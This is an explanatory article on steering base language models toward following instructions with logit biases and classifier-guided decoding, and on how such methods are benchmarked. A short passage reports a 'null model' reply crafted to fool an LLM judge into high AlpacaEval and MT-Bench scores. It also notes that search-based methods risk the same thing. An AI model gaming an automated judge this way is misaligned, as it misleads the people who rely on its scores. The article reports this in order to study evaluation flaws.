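# Steering base language models toward instruction following: the limits of decoding-time control and what tuning adds

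## What a base model does with an instruction

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. To make a chat assistant, developers usually start by training the network on a very large body of text to predict how that text continues. The result is called a base model. They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses and on judgments of which responses are better, until it answers requests reliably. A base model's training text may well contain thousands of tiramisu recipes, but when given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the model often writes something other than a recipe.

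Researchers have tried to skip the second stage by controlling what the base model writes without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. This sometimes works surprisingly well but often falls short. The reasons start with how a base model produces text.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, give a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens. At each step the network takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

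p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only three tokens could follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and a line break: "Give", "Thanks" and "Ingredients", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing, but adding 2 to "Ingredients" alone makes it as likely as "Give".

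The model's software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, until it draws a special token that marks the end. (Some experiments use greedy decoding instead, which takes the most likely token at every step.) The probability of a whole response y to a request x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

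This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact, so a method that changes next-token probabilities also changes the distribution over whole responses. A 100-token response has a probability of only about one in 38,000 even if each token has a probability of 90%. Any single wording of a recipe is therefore improbable, and the chance of getting an acceptable one is the total probability of all the acceptable wordings.

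Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability p of each next token in the training text, by minimising the average of −log p over all positions. This objective has no term that specifically rewards carrying out a request.

### How the request goes wrong

People write "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" in many kinds of document, and only some of them continue with a recipe. The line might be part of a list of sample queries. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this request to illustrate the resulting failure, in which the model continues the list with "Give me a recipe for cake". The line might also open a thread on a cooking forum, where a good prediction of the rest of the page could be a user name, a date and a reply from a second member who wants the recipe too.

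Sometimes the model writes the recipe and then carries on with reader comments, a second dessert or a new question that it goes on to answer, because web pages seldom end where an answer ends. Stopping matters a good deal. When Hewitt and colleagues adjusted a base model's output with three hand-written rules, removing the rule that favours ending the text did more damage than removing either of the others.

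In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. The model listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small additions. Vicuna-13B, which they had made by tuning the same base model on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. Yet LLaMA was competitive on conventional tests of knowledge.

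The outcome also depends on how the experimenter presents the request. Most experiments label one turn as the user's and the next as the assistant's, so that the text looks like a transcript in which an answer comes next. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when they used the labels of Gemma's own chat format. They had to change the labels slightly to test the model.

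### What counts as following an instruction

No sharp line separates following an instruction from failing to, so Hewitt and colleagues compare each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. A judge picks the better response to each prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts it wins, and 50% means parity. Untuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 2.4%, and untuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 4.7%. In Hewitt and colleagues' experience, the usual output of base models scores in the low single digits, and models with reasonable responses score above 10%.

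Their judge comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both writes the responses that the tested model's are compared with and judges each pair. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

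The judge is biased toward long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to get a length-controlled win rate. This narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

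A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. The instruction-tuned Alpaca-7B has a length-controlled win rate of only 5.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, barely higher than untuned OLMo's win rate against its own tuned version.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, tests conversation with 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answers on a scale up to ten. In pairwise comparisons, its verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. It also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

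A more serious flaw in both benchmarks is that a reply can score well without following the instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction, yet reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench. The reply was crafted to deceive the judge, so an ordinary model is unlikely to produce it by chance. The risk is greater for methods that search for outputs that a scoring model rates highly.

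IFEval uses short programs instead of judges to check responses. Its 541 prompts, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), contain 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or a given closing phrase. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it also checks the response after deleting markdown emphasis, the first line or the last line, so that an opening "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. On the strict score, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts.

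These checks cover form only. A response to a request for a tiramisu recipe without commas passes if it has no commas, even if it is useless as a recipe. Even a model with no pretraining can pass some of the checks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapted a randomly initialized version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 network, which reached 26.6% on IFEval. The pretrained network reached 68.5% at best. Models can also learn the test's particular constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with constraints that were new to the models, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints.

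### Distance from the base model

Besides asking how good the responses are, one can ask how far a method has moved the model. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a new distribution P and the base model's distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose a model either writes a tiramisu recipe or writes something else. The base model gives the recipe a probability of 10%, and an adjusted model gives it 50%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the adjusted model from the base model is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so swapping the distributions in this example gives a different value, about 0.37.

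If the base model writes the recipe one time in ten, a model that always writes it has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, from the base model. If the base model writes it only one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9, and if it never writes it, the divergence is infinite. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the obstacle is a very small probability.

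Methods that leave the weights fixed act on the model's output, inputs or internal state. The simplest, a per-token bias, adds a set amount to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling each token. Others sample many responses and keep the one a scoring model rates highest, or combine the base model's logits with those of other models. Still others put explanations and examples before the request, or add a vector to the network's internal activations during generation. Several of these methods need extra computation for every response.

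Methods that change the weights include instruction tuning, which trains on instructions paired with good responses, and preference-based training, which trains on judgments of which responses are better. Most of the computation happens before anyone uses the model, which then generates text at its ordinary speed. The ideal result of standard preference-based training is the base model's own distribution over whole responses, with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. In principle, a method that leaves the weights fixed could produce the same distribution, so the two kinds of method must differ in what information determines the reweighting and in how and when it is computed.

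### Base models that have already seen instructions

Many recent developers mix instructions and responses into the training data of models that they still call base models. If a light adjustment makes a base model follow instructions, the model may have learned how from these examples rather than from predicting ordinary text.

There is fairly good evidence that the two models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments were not pretrained on instruction-tuning data. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 have said publicly that they did not intentionally include any. Nobody outside Meta can be sure about Llama 2, because its training data is not documented in detail. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research, lists it as 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, with no breakdown by source. Hewitt and colleagues used both models because of this uncertainty and reached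 similar conclusions with each.

The Allen Institute's later base models are trained partly on instruction data, and this training is unusually well documented. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a data mix for the end of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reuses that mix's portion of Flan, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. It makes up 5.0% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training, a short late stage on selected data. Another 1.1% comes from the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, an open recipe for tuning. About 8% consists of thinking traces, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The stated purpose is to lay the groundwork for later tuning. In a trial with an earlier version of the mix, instructions and traces together also raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, so developers have a reason to include them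 apart from later tuning.

The Olmo team replaced the special tokens that separate turns in a chat with blank lines, because trial models trained with those tokens produced them in their own answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0 when the tokens were kept, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. An Olmo 3 base model has been trained on well over a million instructions with responses, but not in the chat format the tuned model uses.

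Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which describes a 3-billion-parameter model, reports using instruction and reasoning datasets in the last of three pretraining stages. Alibaba's first *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) already mentions high-quality instruction data in pretraining, and Yang and colleagues state that such data in Qwen2 is meant to improve instruction following. Earlier Qwen models also filtered and wrote part of Qwen2's training text. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the tuned Qwen2-72B-Instruct generated synthetic data for Qwen2.5, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of tokens from scanned documents that Qwen2.5 had cleaned up. Text that these models write or clean up can bring an assistant's phrasing into the pretraining data even when nobody adds instructions.

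Some base models already refuse requests in an assistant's voice. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests. Two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, so their training text may include ChatGPT transcripts. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were shorter and blunter.

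Leaked transcripts therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt is probably part of it, since all three models were continuing a text that labelled the next speaker as an assistant, and an assistant in a text may well decline. A test in the discussion under the post supports this. Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain speaker labels and all of them when it opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant. In many of these refusals, the model only said that it did not understand or was unable to comply. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can shift them considerably.

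One precaution is to test an earlier snapshot of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly use the last checkpoint from the first training stage of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, before the developers added the documented instruction data. The earlier training data still includes chat transcripts that people post online and, for SmolLM3, pages from sites such as StackExchange, where answers follow questions. The tuned versions need the same scrutiny because both models' later training included data built around IFEval's rules, which probably accounts for some of the tuned versions' lead on that test.

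## Biasing the next token: what it can and cannot change

A per-token bias adds an amount b(w) to the logit of a token w. Because softmax exponentiates each logit, the addition multiplies the token's weight by exp(b(w)). If p is the base model's next-token distribution, the biased distribution is

p′(w) = p(w) · exp(b(w)) / Σᵥ p(v) · exp(b(v))

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of any two tokens u and v:

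log( p′(u) / p′(v) ) = log( p(u) / p(v) ) + b(u) − b(v)

The log-odds of token u against token v is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The bias shifts it by b(u) − b(v), whatever the two probabilities were. Two tokens with the same bias keep their original ratio, so biasing a handful of tokens doesn't change the base model's relative probabilities for the others.

### The same bias at every position

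Suppose a good reply to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" opens with the title "Tiramisu", and the base model gives this word (treated here as a single token) a 1% probability at the start of the answer. A bias of +4 multiplies its weight by e⁴, about 54.6. The new probability is 0.546 / (0.546 + 0.99), or about 36%. The probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, from a total of 99% to about 64%.

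Under greedy decoding, a bias matters only if it changes which token is most likely. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 50% and "Tiramisu" 1%, "Tiramisu" needs a bias of more than ln 50, about 3.9, to be chosen, so +4 is just enough and +3.5 has no effect on the output.

But the bias also applies at every later position. Wherever the base model gives "Tiramisu" 1%, the biased model gives it 36%, so the title soon reappears among the ingredients and in the method. Over 100 such positions, the expected number of occurrences rises from 1 to 36. A bias of +2 would reduce this to about 7, but it would also cut the chance of the right opening to 7%. No single value of the bias works, because it is the same whether or not the title belongs at that position.

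Yang and Klein (2021) saw this repetition in *FUDGE* when they tried to make GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 345 million weights, write about topics such as space or religion. One of their baselines adds a fixed amount to the logit of every word on a list for the topic. Even after they tuned the amount, the model often just repeated the listed words. Their main score counts different topical words that are not on the list, so repeating listed words does not raise it. The biased model averaged 0.14 such words per text, fewer than the 0.22 of unsteered GPT-2.

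Human raters judged 49% of the biased texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of GPT-2's unsteered texts. But they rated the biased texts only 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.1 for the unsteered ones. Perplexity, an automatic measure that is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily, did not reflect this damage. It improved from 37.1 to 33.8, presumably because a repeated word is easy to predict.

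### A bias that reproduces any tuned model

The word-list bias fails because it ignores the context. Now let the bias depend on the request x and on everything written so far, y₁ to yₜ₋₁, and set it to

b(w) = log p_tuned(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_base(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Multiplying the base model's probability of token w by exp(b(w)) gives exactly the tuned model's probability, and the results already sum to one. This holds at every step, so by the chain rule it also holds for whole responses. The method works for any two models with the same vocabulary, since softmax never produces a probability of zero.

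In the tiramisu example, suppose a tuned model gives the title a probability of 36% at the start of the answer and otherwise agrees with the base model. The bias at the start is then about +3.6 for "Tiramisu" and −0.4 for every other token, the same gap of 4 as before. The bias is zero everywhere else, so the title appears where it should and doesn't repeat.

So a bias on the next token can in principle turn a base model into any tuned model. In practice, a method is limited by the information that goes into its bias. For Qwen2's vocabulary, a fixed bias consists of 151,643 numbers. A bias that depended on only the last two tokens would need that many numbers for each of 23 billion pairs. These are too many to write down, so a program has to compute them as the text grows. The formula above does this using the tuned model, which the bias was meant to replace.

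The identity also does not show that the base model contributes anything. It would hold even if the base model had random weights, in which case the bias would supply everything. Judging a method therefore requires knowing where its bias comes from and how much of the resulting behavior comes from the bias rather than the base model.

### Where a better bias can come from

Before instruction-tuned assistants became common, researchers worked on what they called controlled text generation: getting a base model to write positively, without toxicity or about a given topic. Bayes' rule describes what the bias should be. For an attribute a, such as positive sentiment,

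p(w | context, a) ∝ p(w | context) · p(a | context, w)

The ideal bias on w is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the text will have the attribute if w comes next. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate this probability.

An early and influential method, PPLM (*Plug and Play Language Models*; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), changes the logits indirectly by shifting the model's stored internal state. It uses a word list or a one-layer classifier to score the desired attribute. At each step, PPLM computes how a small change to the state would raise that score. It shifts the state in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then computes the logits for the next token. A penalty on the KL divergence from the unshifted model helps to keep the text fluent.

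Raters found 46.9% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, compared with 11.1% for unsteered GPT-2. A version that also drew several samples and kept the best scored 47.8%, compared with 35.7% for direct reweighting of the output. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the internal state works better than reweighting the output, because reweighting a list of words does not make related words outside the list more likely.

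FUDGE is good evidence that the problem was the word list and not biasing the output. It changes only the logits, yet in Yang and Klein's tests it averaged 0.59 new topical words per text against 0.48 for PPLM, and raters found 74% of its texts on topic against 45%. Its bias comes from a classifier that forecasts, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Such a forecast is a value function. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut complete texts off at many points and gave every fragment the label of the whole text. At each step, the classifier scores the 200 most likely next tokens, and FUDGE adds the logarithms of these forecasts to the logits. The bias can therefore favor unlisted words that lead to listed ones, as in a text about space where a "mysterious ship" leads to "Earth" and only "Earth" is on the list.

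Another test of FUDGE used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 Medium had to add a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The unsteered model and PPLM never succeeded. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%. After a line ending in "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of earlier.

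A classifier normally has to run once for every candidate token, which is slow with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) replaces the classifier with a small language model trained on texts labelled, for example, as positive or negative. The small model predicts the next token twice, once under each label. Bayes' rule then gives, for every candidate, the probability that the text is positive if that token comes next. GeDi raises this probability to a power greater than one to strengthen the effect, then multiplies it by the large model's probability for the same token. It also drops some of the lowest-scoring candidates.

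Contrasting the two labels cancels what they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely under both labels, so the word gets little or no bias. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from the small model, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. The same model controlled the tone of passages from books when they used it to bias the larger GPT-2 XL. This biasing raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, compared with 3.116 seconds for PPLM.

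Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dropped the classifier and simply subtracted logits. They fine-tuned one model, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted one. The bias is α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the two models' logits and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities,

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · ( p⁺(w) / p⁻(w) )^α

GPT-2 Large continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. Biasing the next token cut the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations was toxic from 52% to 13%. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one GPU, was enough to match GeDi's level of toxicity. On sentiment, the method raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% for neutral prompts. For prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the share reached only 36%.

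The log-ratio identity is a special case of this formula. If the expert is an instruction-tuned model, the anti-expert is its own base model, and α is 1, the base model's probability cancels against the anti-expert's and leaves the tuned model's distribution. This is pointless for a tuned model one already has, but the expert and anti-expert can instead be a smaller tuned model and its base, a method called proxy-tuning.

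The biases can also be found by trial and error. In *BOLT* (2023), Liu, Khalifa and Wang give each position in the response its own set of biases, so BOLT could favour "Tiramisu" at the opening and nowhere else. The model writes a draft, a scoring function rates it for the attribute and fluency, and gradient descent adjusts the biases to improve the score. This repeats until a draft passes or the attempts run out.

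An outside classifier judged that 80% of the method's texts had the intended sentiment. The method generated about 14 tokens a second, roughly seven times as fast as the quickest of the three methods it was compared with. It did less well when each sentence had to contain several given keywords, 4.5 on average. It included 99% of the keywords, but its text had higher perplexity than either competitor's because the many rounds of adjustment had disrupted the model's normal predictions.

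### Why an instruction is not just another attribute

A classifier can judge the sentiment, toxicity, topic, formality and metre of a text without seeing the request that led to it. Whether a response follows an instruction depends on both the response and the request.

A scorer that can handle arbitrary requests needs much of the knowledge one wants from the assistant itself. If someone asks for an egg-free tiramisu recipe for six, the scorer has to recognise a recipe, check that the quantities suit six people, and catch the ladyfingers, which normally contain eggs. For the next request, it may have to check French grammar or a Python function. To supply a bias, it must also make these checks on unfinished responses, with each plausible next token added. Training such a scorer requires examples of good and bad responses to a wide range of instructions, which is much the same data that tuning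 uses.

Most instructions also set several conditions at once. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) tested control of sentiment and topic together. PPLM got the sentiment right in 59.7% of its texts and the topic in 86.6%, but both in only 51.9%, about what we would expect if the two were independent. Under the same assumption, a method that meets each condition 75% of the time would meet five together only 24% of the time.

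With an instruction-tuned model, one can state the desired attribute in the prompt. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compares this approach with FUDGE, DExperts and two related methods on a subset of the 17 datasets in its benchmark, ConGenBench. For sentiment, the prompt gave the opening of a text and asked the model to continue it and make the output positive. The researchers did no prompt engineering. Paid raters scored the results from 1 to 10, and one of the researchers wrote continuations as a human baseline.

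On avoiding toxicity, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.48 without steering, 7.22 with DExperts and 7.38 with FUDGE. The instruction-tuned version scored 7.86 with a plain prompt, close to the human baseline of 7.92. On sentiment, prompting scored 8.11 and the best steering method 7.63. The standard deviations are around 0.4 to 0.5 points, so no single gap is very impressive, but prompting scored higher on nearly every task of this kind. Steering the tuned model gave about the same scores as steering the base model.

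Prompting was less reliable when the constraint was a count. The tuned Mistral wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time when prompted to, and every time with NeuroLogic, a method that writes out a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the result. When the constraint was exactly five words, it complied 12% of the time with a prompt and 3% with NeuroLogic, and no method produced exactly two verbs when that was the constraint.

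The task closest to an ordinary instruction was to write a short ironic story from a writing prompt. Ashok and Póczos note that a base model cannot do this reliably and that the task requires a model that follows instructions. There are no results for FUDGE and NeuroLogic on this task because they were too slow.

Lorandi and Belz reached a partly different conclusion. They ran 12 systems on the same four datasets and scored them with the same automatic measures, averaging the scores of three classifiers where earlier work had often relied on one. The results below compare the systems discussed above with the better of Lorandi and Belz's two prompted models on sentiment and topic.

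| System | Intended sentiment | Intended topic |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, prompted without examples | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | not tested |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested |

They conclude that specialised systems beat prompted general-purpose models. On sentiment, GeDi did so only by a small margin, and the tuned Llama model easily beat the other three specialised systems. The gap on topic is much larger, but GeDi may have had an advantage because the four topics and all three topic classifiers came from AG News, a collection of news articles that GeDi's developers had also used. The study had no human raters, so it cannot show whether people would agree with the classifiers.

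It does show how much the published figures can change in a new run. BOLT's score fell from the 80.1% in its original paper to 64.9% on the same prompts, and DExperts fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. With two sentiments to choose from, a model with no steering would be expected to score 50%, so something may have gone wrong in the new run, especially since Ashok and Póczos found that DExperts reduced toxicity. PPLM scored slightly higher than its developers had reported.

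Both comparisons cover much less than general instruction following. A specialised scorer can match or beat a prompt on the attribute it was built for. But controlling a new attribute requires a new scorer, while a tuned model needs only another sentence in the prompt.

### Three hand-written rules

If following instructions takes a scorer that understands them, a bias that takes no account of the request's meaning should fail. Hewitt and colleagues found a striking counterexample. They wrote three rules in about 20 lines of Python, each of which adds a score to certain tokens. The sum of the scores, r(w, x), defines a tiny language model p_rules through softmax, which they multiply with the base model:

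p_a(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is all the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Since p_rules is proportional to exp(r), this formula applies r as a per-token bias.

One rule favours ending the response, because the base model otherwise tends to keep writing. It adds 0.06 to the end-of-text token's logit for each token already written. After 50 tokens the bonus is 3, which multiplies the odds of ending by about 20, and after 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies them by about 400.

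Another rule adds a fixed bias to 15 tokens. Eight get a penalty, including the angle bracket and the vertical bar, which form the labels that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Without the penalty, the model tends to reproduce these labels instead of answering. "I", "We" and "should" are also penalized, because the base model often used them to decline or hedge. The penalty of 6 on "should" divides its probability relative to an unbiased token by about 400. The other seven tokens, which are markdown symbols, white space and the exclamation mark, get a bonus of 1.

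The last rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. During development, the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then produced variations on it. Common words such as "the" and "of" soon all have the same penalty, which leaves their probabilities relative to one another unchanged, so the rule mainly favours words that are new to the text. The published code also penalises words that appear in the instruction. In a reply to the tiramisu request, "recipe" is therefore penalised from the start, which makes the model less likely to copy the request but also less likely to use the obvious word in its answer.

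With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against a version tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully selected instructions with responses. Without any rules it won 2.4%. Removing one rule at a time gave these results:

| Rule removed | What it adds to the logit | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Favour ending | 0 at first, rising by 0.06 per token | 10.4% |
| Penalise used tokens | −1.5 | 14.3% |
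| Shift 15 tokens | −3 to −6 for eight, +1 for seven | 16.3% |

The three losses add up to 32 points, but the rules together gain only 22. The rules therefore depend on each other, which makes sense if one remaining fault is enough to spoil an answer. A response that never ends or consists of labels still loses, even if the other faults are fixed. Even so, each pair of rules lifted the model above the 10% that Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses.

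All this was done with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step after the rules are applied. The rules contain nothing about recipes, history or sport, so whatever made an answer fit its request must have come from the base model.

### The base model already matches answers to requests

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. They drew pairs of instructions, with their responses, from the data used to train Alpaca. Guessing would succeed half the time. Untuned Llama-2-7B passed in 80.4% of cases, and the tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. On this measure, tuning did not make either model better at matching responses to instructions.

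A base model can pass this test and still fail to answer, because some other text may be more likely than both responses. With made-up numbers, suppose that after the tiramisu request a good recipe has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and a good explanation of photosynthesis 10⁻⁹⁰. The model correctly ranks the recipe higher, by a factor of 10³⁰, but if another line of sample queries has a probability of 10⁻¹², the model will almost always write that instead.

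This explains how such crude rules can work. They lower the probability of openings and continuations that don't belong in an answer. Remaining tokens with equal bias keep the probability ratios the base model gave them, and the base model already gives higher probability to words that fit the request. The bias therefore needs to carry very little information about the instruction. As further support, Hewitt and colleagues found that response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions, still produces a model that follows instructions.

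However, the ranking test is easy. A tiramisu recipe and an explanation of photosynthesis share hardly any vocabulary, so a model can pick the right one by topic alone. The test does not compare a good recipe with a bad one, or a correct sum with a wrong one. It also ranks responses by their total probability, which falls with length, so a short response to the wrong instruction can score higher than a long response to the right one. This may explain some of the failures in both versions of the model.

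The three example responses in Hewitt and colleagues' paper fit this reading. When asked how US states got their names, the model with rules described the country's size, its population and its first European settlers. When asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, it listed musicals and films. Both responses are on topic, but neither answers the question. Hewitt and colleagues consider only the third response, an explanation of kickball, really good. They did not pick the examples for quality, however, and they say that many other responses are more reasonable.

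A win rate of 24.4% is also far from parity, and the opposing model was trained on only about a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues chose the tokens and weights by hand using a separate set of 56 instructions, so the bias partly reflects their knowledge of how this model tends to fail. They report results only for Llama-2-7B. The penalties on brackets and bars suit one way of labelling the turns, and another model or format might need a different list.

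The fixed biases have the same weakness as the one on "Tiramisu". The penalty of 5 on "I" stops many needless refusals, but it also applies when someone asks for a cover letter or a story in the first person. The penalty on the angle bracket applies even when someone asks for a web page. The bonus for ending keeps growing even if the user wants a thousand-word essay. After 250 tokens it has multiplied the odds of stopping by about three million, and every response ended before that point.

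## Why steering one token at a time misses the response as a whole

Whether a response follows an instruction often depends on the whole text, but the model chooses each token before generating the later ones. For example, a recipe for egg-free tiramisu can avoid eggs until the last line, where the cook is supposed to brush the top with beaten egg. A good bias on the next token therefore has to account for what is likely to follow.

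### The reweighted distribution

Suppose a scorer gives every complete response y a number, score(y), that is higher for better responses. The reweighted distribution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with this score:

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and the positive number β sets how strongly the score affects them. With β = 1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7, and with β = 0.5 by about 7.4. For a yes-or-no requirement, the factor can be 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, which gives the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being good.

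Generating from p* token by token requires its next-token probabilities. A prefix is the first t tokens of a response, and its probability under p* is the sum over all complete responses that begin with it. Every term in this sum contains the base model's probability of the prefix. Taking that out leaves

p*(y₁, …, yₜ | x) = p(y₁, …, yₜ | x) · V(y₁, …, yₜ) / Z(x)

Here V, the value of the prefix, is the average of exp(score(y)/β) over the completions that the base model would write from there. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter gives the exact rule:

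p*(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · V(y₁, …, yₜ) / V(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the ideal bias for each token is the logarithm of the value of the prefix it produces. For a yes-or-no requirement, that value is the probability that the response meets it, and the formula reduces to the one Bayes' rule gives for a single attribute.

With graded scores, the value averages the exponentials of the scores, not the scores themselves. Suppose one prefix always leads to a score of 2, and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both have an average score of 2, but with β = 1 their values are 7.4 and 27.8, so the rule favours the riskier prefix by a factor of nearly four.

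### A two-step example

Suppose the base model begins its reply to the tiramisu request by continuing the list of requests (A) 90% of the time and by starting an answer (B) 10% of the time. It then writes a good ending 90% of the time after B but only 1% of the time after A, perhaps when the list turns out to introduce a page of recipes.

The values are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, so the exact rule gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. B then has a probability of 91%. The rule is equivalent to a bias of ln 90, about 4.5, in favour of B.

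A method that uses the score only at the last step does not favor B at the start. It picks A 90% of the time and then forces an ending that the base model would almost never write after A.

| Response | Base model | Exact conditioning | Score seen only at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| A, bad ending | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| B, good ending | 9% | 91% | 10% |
| B, bad ending | 1% | 0% | 0% |

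The local method and exact conditioning both always produce a good ending, so checking only the ending cannot distinguish them. Their KL divergences from the base model do differ, at 4.2 for the local method and 2.3 for exact conditioning, which is the smallest possible for any distribution that always produces a good ending.

Locally constrained decoding, a common way of enforcing formal rules, has this problem. At each step it removes the tokens that would break the rule immediately and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. If the rule is to avoid the letter "e", the method lets the model write "All of a" and then blocks "sudden", almost the only natural continuation. An exact value would have been low as soon as the phrase began.

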